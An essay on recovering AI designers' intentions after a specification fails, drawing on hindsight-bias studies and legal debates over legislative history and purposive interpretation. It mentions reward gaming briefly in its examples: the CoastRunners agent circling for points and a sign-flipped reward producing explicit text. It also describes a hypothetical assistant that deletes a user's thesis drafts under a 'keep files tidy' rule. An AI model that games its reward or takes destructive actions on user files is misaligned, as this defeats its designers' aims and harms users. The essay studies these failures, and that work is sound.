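Many failures of AI specifications are surprising at first but very easy to explain afterwards. Anyone who learns how CoastRunners awards points can easily see why an agent might circle in a lagoon. On Pezzo's account, designers would be most prone to remember these failures as foreseeable. If a model misbehaves for reasons nobody can find, its designers may instead forget suspicions they had. Their memories might change again if someone later finds the cause, so it matters whether they described what they had expected before or after the team had an explanation.

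Whether people overstate how foreseeable a bad outcome was may depend on whether they could be blamed for it. Bernstein and colleagues describe a study of a factory layoff in which the workers who lost their jobs called it less foreseeable than other workers and local residents did. Business students playing a stock market game similarly thought their bad results were less foreseeable than their good ones. But after Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his supporters overestimated how likely his opponent's victory had been. Roese and Vohs think control may explain the difference. People who had some control over a bad outcome avoid blame by saying that nobody could have predicted it, while spectators can flatter themselves that they knew it would happen. If so, designers will tend to understate what they foresaw about their own system, and outside critics will tend to overstate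 what the designers should have foreseen. An investigator can't correct for both errors by averaging the two accounts, because there is no reason to think the errors are equally large.

### What reduces the bias

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might help.

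In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether warning people about hindsight bias reduces it in a legal judgment. In their scenario, a city had decided not to pay for someone to watch a drawbridge that might become blocked and cause a flood. Participants had to apply the rule that the city should take the precaution if the chance of a flood was greater than 10 percent. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 24 percent thought the precaution necessary. Among those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it. In a third group, who knew about the flood but were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56 percent did.

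These participants had no earlier judgment of their own to remember. They were judging what a reasonable city would have done, which is close to judging what designers would have said about a case they never considered. Someone who has just watched a system exploit a loophole may feel that any competent designer must have meant to close it. By the same reasoning, people who know only the specification would be better judges of how obvious the loophole was before the system exploited it.

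The best-supported remedy is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, clinicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to explain why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less bias, though some remained. The method can backfire if people have to produce too many alternatives, because they may take the difficulty of thinking of more as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for no more than two or three.

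They call this strategy consistently effective. Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis, however, found that hindsight bias was on average no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Both conclusions can be right if many of those studies used weak measures, such as warnings. In *Hindsight Bias*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) accept that asking people to imagine other outcomes sometimes works, but say that a sizable reduction typically takes great effort.

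For a design team, the exercise might be to describe two other behaviors the reward could have produced, and why. This should make the designers less confident that the failure was obvious, but it can't recover what they actually expected. Suppose a designer originally gave the failure a 10 percent chance, and after the exercise she lowers her recalled estimate from 40 percent to 20. Her answer is now more accurate, but she is still guessing rather than remembering.

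Memory itself seems to depend more on what people do when they first form an expectation. In the 1988 study by Hell and colleagues, people who gave reasons for their original answers showed less bias later, as did people who had a financial incentive to remember them. Explaining a choice at the time may therefore help designers remember it, even if nobody keeps the explanation.

### Attitudes and reasons

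Hindsight experiments rarely ask people what they had wanted or meant to do. Blank and colleagues mention only one study, by Rik Pieters and two colleagues in 2006, that extended the findings to intentions to act. Other memory research comes closer to testing this.

In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman describe asking high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed with each other about busing met in small groups to discuss it. Each group also included a well-prepared student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued for the opposite side. After the discussion, students who had opposed busing became much more favorable to it, and most of those who had favored it turned against it.

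The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that their answers could be checked against the first questionnaire. Students in a comparison group that had no such discussion remembered their opinions accurately. Students who had changed their minds remembered opinions much closer to their new ones. On average, those who had originally favored busing recalled having been against it.

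This is more troubling for designers than a distorted probability. These students had written down a real attitude within the past two weeks and knew that the researchers could check their recall against it, yet they didn't seem to notice that they had changed their minds. Something similar may happen to a designer whose standards shift as she judges a system's outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. She might sincerely report her new standard as the one she had all along.

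People can also exaggerate how much they have changed. In a 1984 study by Michael Conway and Michael Ross, students who had taken a study skills course remembered rating their skills lower before the course than they actually had. Students still on the waiting list did not make this error. Ross later proposed that people infer their past attitudes from their present ones, using a rough theory about whether those attitudes are likely to have changed. Someone who expects a course to help will assume that she started out worse. A team that regards a failure as a valuable lesson may likewise remember its original thinking as more naive than it was.

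Memory for reasons may be weaker still. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of these switches, even counting those they claimed only afterwards to have noticed. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

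A choice between two strangers' faces is quick and doesn't matter much, so it may be a poor guide to choices that people care about. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey of moral principles and current controversies, on which participants marked how far they agreed with each statement. The researchers then used a trick with glued paper to change two of the statements to their opposites while leaving the participants' marks the same. When participants read out and explained their answers, 69 percent failed to notice at least one of the two changes. Many argued coherently for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

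Something similar to the moral survey could happen when people write rules for AI systems. Suppose a designer writes a rule, a colleague reverses an exception to it during editing, and somebody asks the designer a year later why she wanted the exception. She might give an excellent reason for wording she never chose. The quality of a designer's reasons is therefore weak evidence that she had them at the time. An earlier draft would be much better evidence, because it could show that the exception had been reversed.

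Neither experiment shows that people never know their reasons. The explanations people gave on unaltered trials may have been accurate. But Johansson and his colleagues found few differences between the explanations for real choices and those for switched ones, which makes such explanations hard to rely on.

### Intentions recalled after the event

Surveys usually ask women after a birth whether they had intended the pregnancy, and governments use the answers to estimate how many births are unintended. By then a woman may love the child and may be reluctant to call the pregnancy unwanted. To find out how much this affects the answers, demographers compare them with what the women said earlier.

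In *On the Validity of Retrospective Assessments of Pregnancy Intention* (2002), Theodore Joyce, Robert Kaestner and Sanders Korenman used data from a long-running American survey to compare answers women gave during pregnancy with answers given after the birth. They found no evidence that asking afterwards produced misleading estimates of the number of unintended births. But Michael Koenig and colleagues reported a discrepancy in 2006 among women in rural India, whom they had asked whether they wanted more children and interviewed again several years later. Estimates of unwanted childbearing were higher when based on the women's earlier answers than on what they said after giving birth.

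The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. The American women first answered when they already knew they were pregnant, so any effect of the news on their memory could have come before the first interview. A design team would have the same problem if it first wrote down its intent a week after the first strange training run. The Indian women first answered before conceiving, which is a better baseline, but over several years some who had not wanted a birth may have come to want it by the time they conceived. A mismatch between a woman's early and later answers therefore doesn't prove that her memory failed.

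The American finding also concerns totals. An estimate of the number of unintended births can be accurate even if individual women misremember, as long as their errors cancel out. An accurate total may be enough for a government, but a company that wants to know what one designer meant needs that designer's answer to be accurate.

### Suggestions from the person asking

People can also pick up false memories from whoever asks the questions. Radha Appan and Glenn Browne studied this in software development, where analysts interview future users to find out what a new system must do. In their experiment, reported in *The Impact of Analyst-Induced Misinformation on the Requirements Elicitation Process* (2012), the analyst's side introduced statements that conflicted with what users knew or believed. When the users later gave their requirements, they repeated some of these statements instead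 of their own facts and beliefs.

The experiment is the closest in subject matter to AI design, since requirements are a kind of specification and the users were trying to report their own knowledge and beliefs. An investigator could easily cause the same error after an AI failure. The question "When you rewarded points to encourage the boat to finish, did you consider targets that reappear?" already contains a claim about why the designer chose the score. A designer who chose it because it was convenient might accept that better-sounding reason without noticing. It would be safer to ask her first what the reward was for, and only then mention the circling boat and other people's explanations.

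Team members can alter each other's memories of what they intended. If the most senior designer opens a meeting by explaining what everyone had meant, the others may come to remember it that way, and their agreement will then provide little further evidence for her account. Written answers collected separately before the meeting would be more informative.

### From the laboratory to a design team

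Many participants in these experiments were students answering questions about matters they had no part in. Roese and Vohs report mixed evidence on whether experts show less hindsight bias. The earlier meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the later one, which defined expertise more narrowly, found no relation. Roese and Vohs also cite a study in which investment bankers who showed more hindsight bias earned less than others. Skill at designing reward functions may improve a designer's predictions without improving her memory of them.

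Access to records is probably a more important difference. Participants had to rely on memory because the researchers were testing it, whereas designers can often search old messages, drafts and code. Bernstein and colleagues report that most researchers think the bias in memory designs arises because people reconstruct their original answer when they can't retrieve it. A designer who finds a message in which she gave a failure a 10 percent chance doesn't need to reconstruct the number, though she may still have to reconstruct what she meant by "failure".

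The stakes were also low, since people who misremembered their predictions about Nixon did not risk their jobs. Higher stakes could make designers try harder to remember, as the financial incentive apparently did for the people in Hell's study. They could also give designers a reason to protect themselves, and a company facing a lawsuit may prefer the safest account to the most accurate one. Laboratory results are a poor guide to deliberate misstatement because they mostly concern honest errors.

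Finally, the students in the Nixon study worked from a list of 15 outcomes, so each of them had considered whether Nixon would meet Mao. Designers have no such list, and if nobody at OpenAI had thought of a boat circling in a lagoon, there was no earlier estimate for hindsight to distort. The most accurate answer a designer could then give is that she never thought of it. But that answer also relies on memory, and she may find it hard to be sure of it after seeing the boat circle.

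## What do lawmakers' own statements show about what a law meant?

A designer's account of what she meant is easier to trust if somebody wrote down her reasons at the time. Legislatures routinely produce such records before a law passes, including published committee reports explaining the bill, transcripts of debates, and earlier drafts. Lawyers call this material legislative history and have argued for more than a century about whether it shows what a law meant. They have also had to deal with lawmakers who explain a law only after it has caused trouble, as designers do when an AI system surprises them.

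### A rector and some teachers' sons

In 1885 Congress made it illegal to help bring a foreigner to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Two years later the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York hired an English clergyman as its rector, and the government sued. In *Holy Trinity Church v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court accepted that the law's wording covered the contract, but ruled unanimously for the church. Justice David Brewer wrote that something can be within the letter of a statute but outside the statute itself if it is not within "the intention of its makers".

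Part of his evidence was a Senate committee's report on the bill. The committee wrote that it would have preferred "manual labor" or "manual service", but left the broader words alone because it wanted the bill to pass before the session ended and believed that courts would apply them only to manual work. Few AI designers will have a record this good. The committee wrote it before the dispute, discussed the very words at issue and explained why it hadn't corrected them.

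Scholars still disagree about what the committee's statement proves. Adrian Vermeule pointed out in 1998 that the bill did not pass in that session. The Senate returned to it months later, debated and amended it, and still did not insert the word "manual". The final law also made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers and singers, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had taken the general words to cover only manual work. Carol Chomsky replied in 2000 that the history as a whole supports Brewer. The statement is good evidence of what the committee thought about one draft, but the Senate passed a later one. A design note has the same weakness if the team kept editing the specification afterwards.

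English courts refused for a long time to look at parliamentary debates. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed that in 1992 in *Pepper v Hart*. Malvern College, a private school, let its teachers' sons attend for a fifth of the normal fee, and the teachers owed tax on what this benefit cost the school. They owed tax on a large sum if "cost" meant the average cost of educating a boy, but nothing if it meant only the extra cost of filling an empty place, which their reduced fees covered. Two lower courts had decided for the tax authorities.

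But when the bill was in committee in 1976, somebody asked the responsible minister, Robert Sheldon, about the children of teachers. He answered that the tax would depend on the cost to the employer, which in their case would be "very small indeed". The House of Lords ruled by six to one that judges could consult such a statement, and the teachers won. Judges can consult one only if the law is ambiguous or obscure, or its literal meaning absurd; the statement comes from a minister or another promoter of the bill; and the statement is clear. Sheldon's answer is unusually strong evidence because he was talking about the very situation the court had to decide.

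It is less clear whose intention the minister was expressing. Lord Steyn, another senior judge, argued in a lecture published in 2001 as *Pepper v Hart: A Re-examination* that a minister speaks for the government, and that judges who treat his explanation as Parliament's intention confuse the two. The exchange may have taken place late at night in a nearly empty chamber. Steyn preferred to justify the decision more narrowly, on the ground that a government which has given Parliament an assurance about a tax shouldn't be allowed to go back on it.

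His alternative would also make sense for AI companies. If a company's spokesman announces that its chatbot will never give a certain kind of advice, users can fairly hold the company to that. But the announcement may reveal little about what the people who wrote the chatbot's rules intended.

### The case against legislative history

Textualists object on principle to using legislative history, such as committee reports, because they care about what a law's words meant and Congress passed only those words. "We are governed by laws, not by the intentions of legislators," Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's guide *Statutory Interpretation* (2023). Defenders reply that judges can use a report as evidence of what unclear words mean without treating it as law. The federal judge Robert Katzmann argued that judges who ignore such materials show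 Congress less respect, because Congress makes its purposes known partly through them.

Scalia's objection is about what should bind people, so it has little force against someone who only wants to know what the authors meant. A historian wouldn't disregard a designer's private message because the team had never approved it. The objection does matter if users relied on published rules, since those were all they could read.

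Textualists also warn that people can plant statements in the record. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), for example, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a new law on detainees at Guantánamo Bay applied to cases already under way. Senators Jon Kyl and Lindsey Graham had put what looked like a live conversation about that question into the Congressional Record, but the Court observed that they appeared to have inserted it after the Senate's debate.

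Defenders respond to such episodes by ranking the sources, usually with committee reports at the top. Justice Sonia Sotomayor has explained, according to the Congressional Research Service, that these reports circulate with the bill and that members and their staff rely on them. If a committee misdescribes a bill, colleagues who want a different result may therefore contradict it. Design teams can get some of the same protection by circulating the reasons for a rule to everyone who must approve it, including those who argued against it.

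Ranking doesn't remove the danger that a judge will choose whichever statements suit him. Judge Harold Leventhal compared using legislative history to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends". Its defenders' best answer is that judges who avoid it can still pick among dictionaries and rules of interpretation. Settling the ranking before reading the material also helps. Someone investigating an AI failure could, for example, first decide that an approved design document will count for more than a chat message, and then search for evidence on both sides.

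Finally, textualists doubt that a legislature has a single intention for any record to reveal. James Landis replied that members can adopt a committee's explanation by relying on it. His reply depends partly on whether members do rely on committee reports in this way, and for a long time nobody had asked many of the people who would know.

### What congressional drafters say

Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, interviewed 137 congressional staff members over five months in 2011 and 2012, asking each 171 questions. There is no list of which of Congress's 6,099 staff members draft laws, so they concentrated on lawyers who worked for committees or for the two Offices of Legislative Counsel, which employ nonpartisan professional drafters. They estimated there were about 650 such lawyers. Their respondents came almost equally from the two parties and the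 two chambers, but they were volunteers, and they seem to have been older than their colleagues and to have attended higher-ranked law schools.

More than 90 percent of respondents agreed that legislative history serves to explain a law's purpose and the meaning of particular terms. But 94 percent said it was also meant to influence the government agencies that would apply the law, and 92 percent said it helped make political deals. One described staging a conversation on the floor to reassure a hesitant member that the bill meant what he thought it meant, and added that people "will say anything at that point". Some volunteered that members also use legislative history to please interest groups or to campaign for reelection. A document written at the time can therefore mislead if its author was trying to get a proposal through, as can a designer's memo asking her managers to approve a launch.

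The respondents trusted some kinds of legislative history far more than others.

| Source | Very reliable | Somewhat reliable | Not reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reports, which explain the final compromise between the two chambers | 71% | 22% | 4% |
| Committee reports supporting the bill | 69% | 28% | 2% |
| Committee reports opposing it | 29% | 48% | 19% |
| Transcripts of hearings | 20% | 50% | 27% |
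| Floor statements supporting the bill | 14% | 61% | 24% |
| Floor statements by party leaders | 12% | 53% | 34% |
| Floor statements opposing the bill | 7% | 45% | 47% |

Gluck and Bressman suspected, but could not confirm with numbers, that respondents trusted the top-rated reports because several people had agreed on them. The low rating for party leaders fits this, since respondents said leaders had little to do with writing the bill and spoke mainly to rally support. By that standard, a chief executive's account of what an AI specification meant would deserve less weight than a document the drafting team had agreed on.

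These percentages measure opinions about reliability. Nobody compared the reports with what lawmakers had intended, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Most respondents also wrote legislative history, which gave them a reason to value it. That can't be the whole explanation, because 79 percent of the professional drafters, who generally don't write it, also thought it useful to courts looking for Congress's intent.

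Respondents volunteered more than sixty times that professional drafters write much of the statutory text. Committee staff give the drafters a policy in outline, and the drafters turn it into legal language. The committee staff, who know the subject better and answer directly to elected members, then write the report. One respondent said that "members don't read text," and some committees, including the Senate Finance Committee, vote only on a description of the bill in ordinary language, never on the statutory text.

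The second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014) uses these findings to challenge the assumption that a law's text is the best evidence of the bargain behind it. Many AI specifications are probably written in a similar way. A policy team may decide how a chatbot should handle medical questions, while an engineer writes the prompt or the grading rubric. If the chatbot then misbehaves, the engineer can explain what the wording was meant to achieve, but only the policy team can say what it had asked for.

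Manning accepts most of these facts but thinks they don't change the case for skepticism about legislative intent. He asks why the views of staff should matter when staff can't pass laws. He also notes that the process produces several texts, including the outline given to the drafters, the committee report and the statute. The survey suggests that the outline and the report may reflect the bargain more closely than the statute does. But Congress votes on the statute, and it could attach the report as an appendix if it wanted the report to count. It has occasionally done so but usually doesn't. He therefore still thinks that what counts as Congress's decision is partly a question of values, which no survey can settle.

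About 15 percent of Gluck and Bressman's respondents volunteered that some details don't belong in a statute, and one said that "little examples of this is what we mean" go in the report. Manning finds this hard to understand, since a report and a statute are both just texts. Designers may find it easier, because they might leave examples out of a prompt to keep the model from copying them too closely. If they keep those examples in a separate document, it is still good evidence of what the prompt was for.

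Manning is more persuasive about individual cases. Three fifths of the respondents said that drafters mean Congress, rather than an agency, to settle major policy questions. That doesn't show what the people who wrote a particular law intended, because they may have been among the other two fifths. Similarly, knowing how an AI company usually writes its rules is weak evidence of what one team meant by one rule.

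### Explanations given after the law has passed

American courts are much more suspicious of statements that lawmakers make after a law has passed. In *United States v. Price* (1960), a tax case, the Supreme Court called the views of a later Congress "a hazardous basis for inferring the intent of an earlier one". Congress can pass a new law declaring what an old one means, and in 1969 the Court gave such a declaration great weight. But a Congress that does this is using its power to legislate, and it need not be recalling what the earlier Congress meant.

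The U.S. Supreme Court gives its reasons most fully in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). A 1986 law protected vaccine makers from lawsuits over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the vaccine was properly prepared and came with proper warnings. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a vaccination in 1992, and her parents blamed the vaccine's design. They would lose if "unavoidable" meant only that the side effects couldn't be avoided with that design, but they might win if it meant that no better design could have avoided them.

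Sotomayor, who sided with the parents in dissent, relied partly on a committee report from 1987, when a new Congress was arranging to fund the compensation scheme that the 1986 law had created. The committee wrote that the earlier law had left courts to decide whether a vaccine was unavoidably unsafe. Scalia, writing for the majority, refused to consider the report and called post-enactment legislative history "a contradiction in terms". He argued that members of the 1987 committee had not necessarily voted for the law, that any who had might have held different views at the time, and that nobody voting in 1986 could have been influenced by a report that didn't exist yet.

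AI designers should worry most about Scalia's point that views change. The students who changed their minds about school busing sincerely misremembered their old opinions within two weeks, and the 1987 committee was writing a year after the vote. Teams change too, so the people who explain a specification may not be the ones who wrote it. Scalia's last reason is less relevant to designers, because it counts against the 1987 report only if legislative history is supposed to show what lawmakers understood when they voted. A designer's later explanation couldn't have influenced her original choice either, but it may still be true, like any witness's testimony.

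The 1987 committee also stated that, during its original work on the bill, it had rejected an amendment to protect manufacturers that failed to develop a safer vaccine. This is more useful than the committee's view of what the law meant because it can be checked against the committee's own records, which usually don't show what everyone had understood.

The House committee's 1986 report did not settle the case either, although it was written before the vote and was the most trusted kind of legislative history. The committee wrote that the provision adopted the "principle" of a well-known legal commentary on products that cannot be made completely safe. Sotomayor took this to mean that courts had to ask in each case whether a better design was feasible. Scalia and Justice Stephen Breyer pointed to the committee's advice, a page later, that people who couldn't prove bad manufacture or labeling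 should use the compensation scheme instead of suing.

Congressional staff are more tolerant of late statements than the courts are. Of Gluck and Bressman's respondents, 65 percent said that legislative history is most reliable in a period around the law's passage, and 40 percent said that this period extends both before and after. Some said that the people who understand a bill best are often too busy finishing it to write anything else until it has passed. Others thought later statements were more honest because nobody needs votes by then. But they wanted those statements made soon after passage, and one said that "a really long delay is fishy."

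Courts distinguish lawmakers' statements made before the vote from those made after it, because the vote makes a law binding. For recovering what a designer meant, a better dividing line is the moment she learned of the problem. If she explains a reward function a week after training begins, before anything odd has happened, her explanation would count as late by the courts' standard, but hindsight about the failure could not have shaped it.

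### Four words in the Affordable Care Act

The dispute that most resembles a design team explaining a system's unexpected behavior concerned President Obama's 2010 health care law. Under the law, each state was to set up an exchange, an online marketplace for health insurance, and the federal government was to do so in any state that didn't. The law also offered tax credits to help people pay for insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". By 2015, 34 states had left the job to the federal government. The challengers in *King v. Burwell* argued that people in those states could not get the credits. Losing them would have made insurance unaffordable for millions.

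For *Four Words That Imperil Health Care Law Were All a Mistake* (2015), published in *The New York Times* a month before the Court ruled, Robert Pear interviewed more than two dozen Democrats and Republicans involved in writing the law. He traced the four words to a sloppy merging of different versions of the bill. Some interviewees called the words "inadvertent" or "a drafting error", and none recalled a plan to withhold credits from states that used the federal exchange. Olympia Snowe, a Republican who had served on one of the Senate committees that wrote the bill, could not remember anyone drawing that distinction.

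Jonathan Gruber, an economist at MIT who had advised the administration on the law, had given a different account. In January 2012 he told an audience that if a state didn't set up an exchange, "your citizens don't get their tax credits". He said he hoped this would push states to act. When a recording of the talk attracted attention in 2014, he told *The New Republic* that he had made a mistake while speaking off the cuff and didn't remember why he had said it. He added that the models he had used to predict the law's effects included credits in every state.

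Pear's article left Gruber out. One complaint in *Four Words That Imperil Health Care Law* (2015), a discussion on the law professor Ann Althouse's blog, was that the omission made it impossible to know what else was missing. Gruber's talk has some advantages as evidence, since he gave it three years before the interviews, when fewer people realized how much might depend on those words. But he had no vote and was trying to persuade states to build exchanges, so he had a reason to exaggerate the penalty for refusing. His models are better evidence than either of his statements, provided he built them before the dispute, because he had to assume something about the credits to calculate anything.

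The Court ruled six to three for the government in June 2015 without citing anybody's recollections. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted that the challengers had the more natural reading of the four words alone, but he found that it fitted badly with the rest of the law. The law told the federal government to set up "such Exchange" where a state did not, which suggested that a federal exchange was meant to replace the state's own. It also required every exchange to serve "qualified individuals", defined as people living in a state that had established an exchange. Read literally, that definition would have left the federal exchanges with no qualified customers.

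Roberts then considered what would happen without the credits. The law made insurers accept sick people at ordinary prices, so premiums would spiral upward unless healthy people bought insurance too. He cited a study predicting that without the credits, premiums in the affected states would rise by 47 percent and enrollment would fall by 70 percent. He found it "implausible that Congress meant the Act to operate in this manner". Scalia replied in dissent that an exchange set up by the federal government is not one established by a state, and that correcting Congress's mistakes was not the Court's job.

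The drafters' testimony is more credible than most explanations after the fact because drafters from both parties agreed. Snowe had voted against the final law and had no obvious reason to rescue it. The testimony also fits the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate from the time, which assumed that people in every state could get credits. A threat to withhold money works only if the states hear about it, so if Congress had intended one, somebody should have remembered it. *The New York Times Demolishes The King v. Burwell Plaintiffs' Case*, by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which sided with the government, treats the interviews as close to decisive.

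Pear's interviews weren't very strong evidence of what the law meant. The people he interviewed knew by 2015 how much harm the challengers' reading would do, and knowing this could have made it seem obvious that nobody had ever meant it. The idea of a threat wasn't absurd either, since the same law threatened to take Medicaid money, which pays for poor people's health care, from states that refused to expand the program. In 2009 the law professor Timothy Jost mentioned limiting tax subsidies to cooperating states as one way Congress could get states to act. His paper shows that the idea existed, but not that Congress adopted it.

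Testimony that nobody discussed withholding the credits doesn't show what people did intend. The drafters may all have assumed, without saying so, that the credits would be available everywhere. Or they may never have connected the credits with the federal exchanges at all, in which case they had no specific intention about credits there, only a general aim of making insurance affordable. After five years, and when the answer matters so much, even an honest witness might not be able to tell which it had been.

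The drafters' testimony didn't support the government's legal argument very well, although the drafters and the government wanted the same result. Jonathan Adler, a law professor who had helped to develop the challenge, pointed this out in a *Washington Post* article excerpted in KFF Health News' *Viewpoints: Don't Trust Health Law Memories* (2015). Some of the drafters were now calling the phrase "established by the State" a mistake, but the government's lawyers had told the Court that it was a technical term that included a federal exchange standing in for a state's.

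An AI team that calls a line in its specification a mistake is likewise making two claims, that it wanted something else and that the line got there by accident. Successive drafts can often confirm the accident, for instance by showing that the line predates the feature it now interferes with. They are less likely to show what the team would have written if it had noticed the conflict.

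## Can purpose be inferred without the authors' testimony?

In *King v. Burwell*, Chief Justice Roberts relied on the law's structure and aim rather than its drafters' memories. Lawyers call this purposive interpretation, which means reading a text in light of its authors' aim. The method could help with an AI specification whose designers have left the company, have forgotten what they meant or have a reason to misreport it.

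### Three versions of the method

English judges set out a procedure in *Heydon's Case* (1584). A religious college had leased land to a man named Heydon, although two tenants called Ware already held it for life. Parliament then dissolved such colleges and canceled recent leases of land in which somebody else had an estate for life. The Wares held their land under a customary form of tenure called copyhold, and it was unclear whether the law's wording covered that. The judges said that anyone interpreting a statute should ask four questions:

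1. What was the law before the act?
2. What "mischief and defect" did that law fail to deal with?
3. What remedy did Parliament choose?
4. What was the true reason for the remedy?

According to the report of *Heydon's Case*, judges should then choose the reading that will "suppress the mischief, and advance the remedy". The mischief was that colleges expecting to lose their land had hurried to grant long leases on it. Counting copyhold as an estate for life helped to stop this, so the judges held Heydon's lease void. The act was about 45 years old by then, and the judges did not need to find anyone who had voted for it to answer the four questions.

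Henry Hart and Albert Sacks gave American lawyers a broader version in *The Legal Process*, their 1958 teaching materials. They told judges to presume, unless the contrary was unmistakable, that a legislature consists of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably. The judge decides what purpose to attribute to the law and picks the reading that best carries it out, but may not give the words a meaning they can't have. Justice Robert Jackson had set a similar limit in 1943, writing that courts should follow a law's "dominating general purpose" only "so far as the meaning of the words fairly permits" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service).

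In 1983, Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, proposed that judges should interpret a law by imagining how the legislators who passed it would have wanted it to apply to the case before them. He called this imaginative reconstruction, and he warned judges not to attribute a later generation's doubts about government regulation to the legislators of the 1930s.

Posner's version is better suited to recovering original intent because it concerns the actual people who wrote the text, including their prejudices and the pressures on them. But it requires a lot of knowledge about those people, and its answers are counterfactual, so they can change with how the question is worded. Hart and Sacks's presumption is easier to apply to a stranger's work but, like Fuller's approach, can produce a purpose that no author held.

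### A rule about tidy files

Suppose a company adds the sentence "Keep the user's files tidy" to the instructions of an AI assistant that works on people's computers. Months later, the assistant deletes eleven old drafts of a user's thesis and keeps only the latest. The employee who wrote the sentence has left, so a colleague tries to infer its purpose using the four questions from *Heydon's Case*.

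She starts with the instructions from before the change, which told the assistant to save its work but not where. To find the problem the change was meant to fix, she searches that month's support tickets. Users had complained that they couldn't find their own documents because the assistant had covered their desktops with temporary files. The change added a general instruction about tidiness, which didn't mention deleting anything. It was probably meant to help people find their files. Deleting drafts defeats that aim for a user who wants to go back to an earlier version, and nobody had complained about old drafts. She concludes that the author didn't mean for the assistant to delete old drafts.

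That conclusion is fairly safe, but it depends heavily on the tickets. If users had been complaining about full disks, the author might have wanted old drafts deleted. If no tickets had survived, the colleague would have had to guess from the word "tidy" what problem the author meant to fix, already knowing that a user had lost her drafts. Purposive interpretation can work without the author's testimony, but it needs evidence about the situation in which the author was writing.

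The same questions are less useful if the assistant renames a file from "asdf_final2" to "Thesis chapter 3, March draft". A stranger would find the file more easily, but its owner might not, because she remembers the old name. So both renaming the file and leaving it alone could serve the aim of helping people find things.

### When the text itself is wrong

"Tidy" is vague enough to allow either answer about the drafts. In other cases the wording plainly covers the unwanted result, and an interpreter who wants to avoid that result must say the text is mistaken. American courts have two doctrines for this.

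Under the absurdity doctrine, a court can refuse to apply a law literally if the result would be absurd. In 1868 the Supreme Court considered the case of a Kentucky sheriff charged with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder. The law made no exception for arrests, but the Court held that Congress couldn't have meant to punish an arrest like this one. In 1930 the Court limited such exceptions to absurdities "so gross as to shock the general moral or common sense".

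The other doctrine concerns a scrivener's error, a clerical slip in a law's text. A 2005 law on class actions let parties request permission to appeal certain orders "not less than 7 days after" the order. Taken literally, this made them wait a week and then set no deadline. Several appeals courts decided that Congress had meant "not more than", and Congress later corrected the text. Some judges objected that the words were clear and that only Congress should change them.

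Scalia would correct a scrivener's error only if the legislature's intended meaning was "absolutely clear". Britain's House of Lords broke this requirement into three parts in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000). A court must be "abundantly sure" of three things: the law's purpose, that the drafter and Parliament inadvertently failed to carry it out, and the substance of what Parliament would have written if it had noticed.

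*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an AI specification that meets all three conditions. The researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. They had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text. An outsider with the rating instructions and the code could identify the purpose, the slip and the correction without speaking to the team.

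Purpose is harder to infer in the case of the CoastRunners boat. If OpenAI wanted its agent to race, an outsider can be confident that the score served that purpose badly and that nobody had noticed. But OpenAI might have fixed this by rewarding progress around the course, adding a bonus for finishing or dropping the game. These fixes differ in how they would treat a boat that makes a detour and still wins. An outsider can therefore be sure that a specification was wrong without knowing what its designers would have replaced it with.

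Lawyers disagree about whether courts should demand so much certainty. Manning argued in 2003 that a result that looks absurd may have been necessary to reach a compromise that outsiders can't see, which is a reason for courts to leave it alone. Ryan Doerfler answered the usual case for caution in *The Scrivener's Error* (2016). He argued that a court also misreads a law when it fails to correct a real mistake, so a rule that guards only against wrong corrections will leave too many real mistakes uncorrected. His argument is especially strong for AI failures, because an investigator can report that a line was probably a slip, and how probable she thinks it is, without having to decide, as a court does, whether to change the effect of a law that people may have relied on.

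### Which purpose?

Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner complained in *Reading Law* (2012) that purposive interpretation is too easy to manipulate, because a law's purposes form a "ladder of abstraction" and an interpreter can choose whichever rung gives the desired result. The purpose of the sentence about tidy files can also be stated at different levels of abstraction.

| Purpose attributed to the sentence | May the assistant delete the thesis drafts? | May it sort the user's own photographs into folders? |
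|---|---|---|
| Stop the assistant from leaving its own files around | No | No |
| Help users find their files | No | Yes |
| Make the assistant more useful | No | Depends on the user |

Purposivists can reply that the colleague doesn't always have to decide how broad the author's purpose was. The answer for the drafts is the same whichever purpose she chooses. For the photographs she does have to choose, and evidence can help her. The tickets were all about the assistant's own clutter, which supports the narrowest purpose. But the author wrote "the user's files", an odd phrase for someone thinking only of the assistant's files. These clues conflict, and appealing to purpose alone won't reconcile them.

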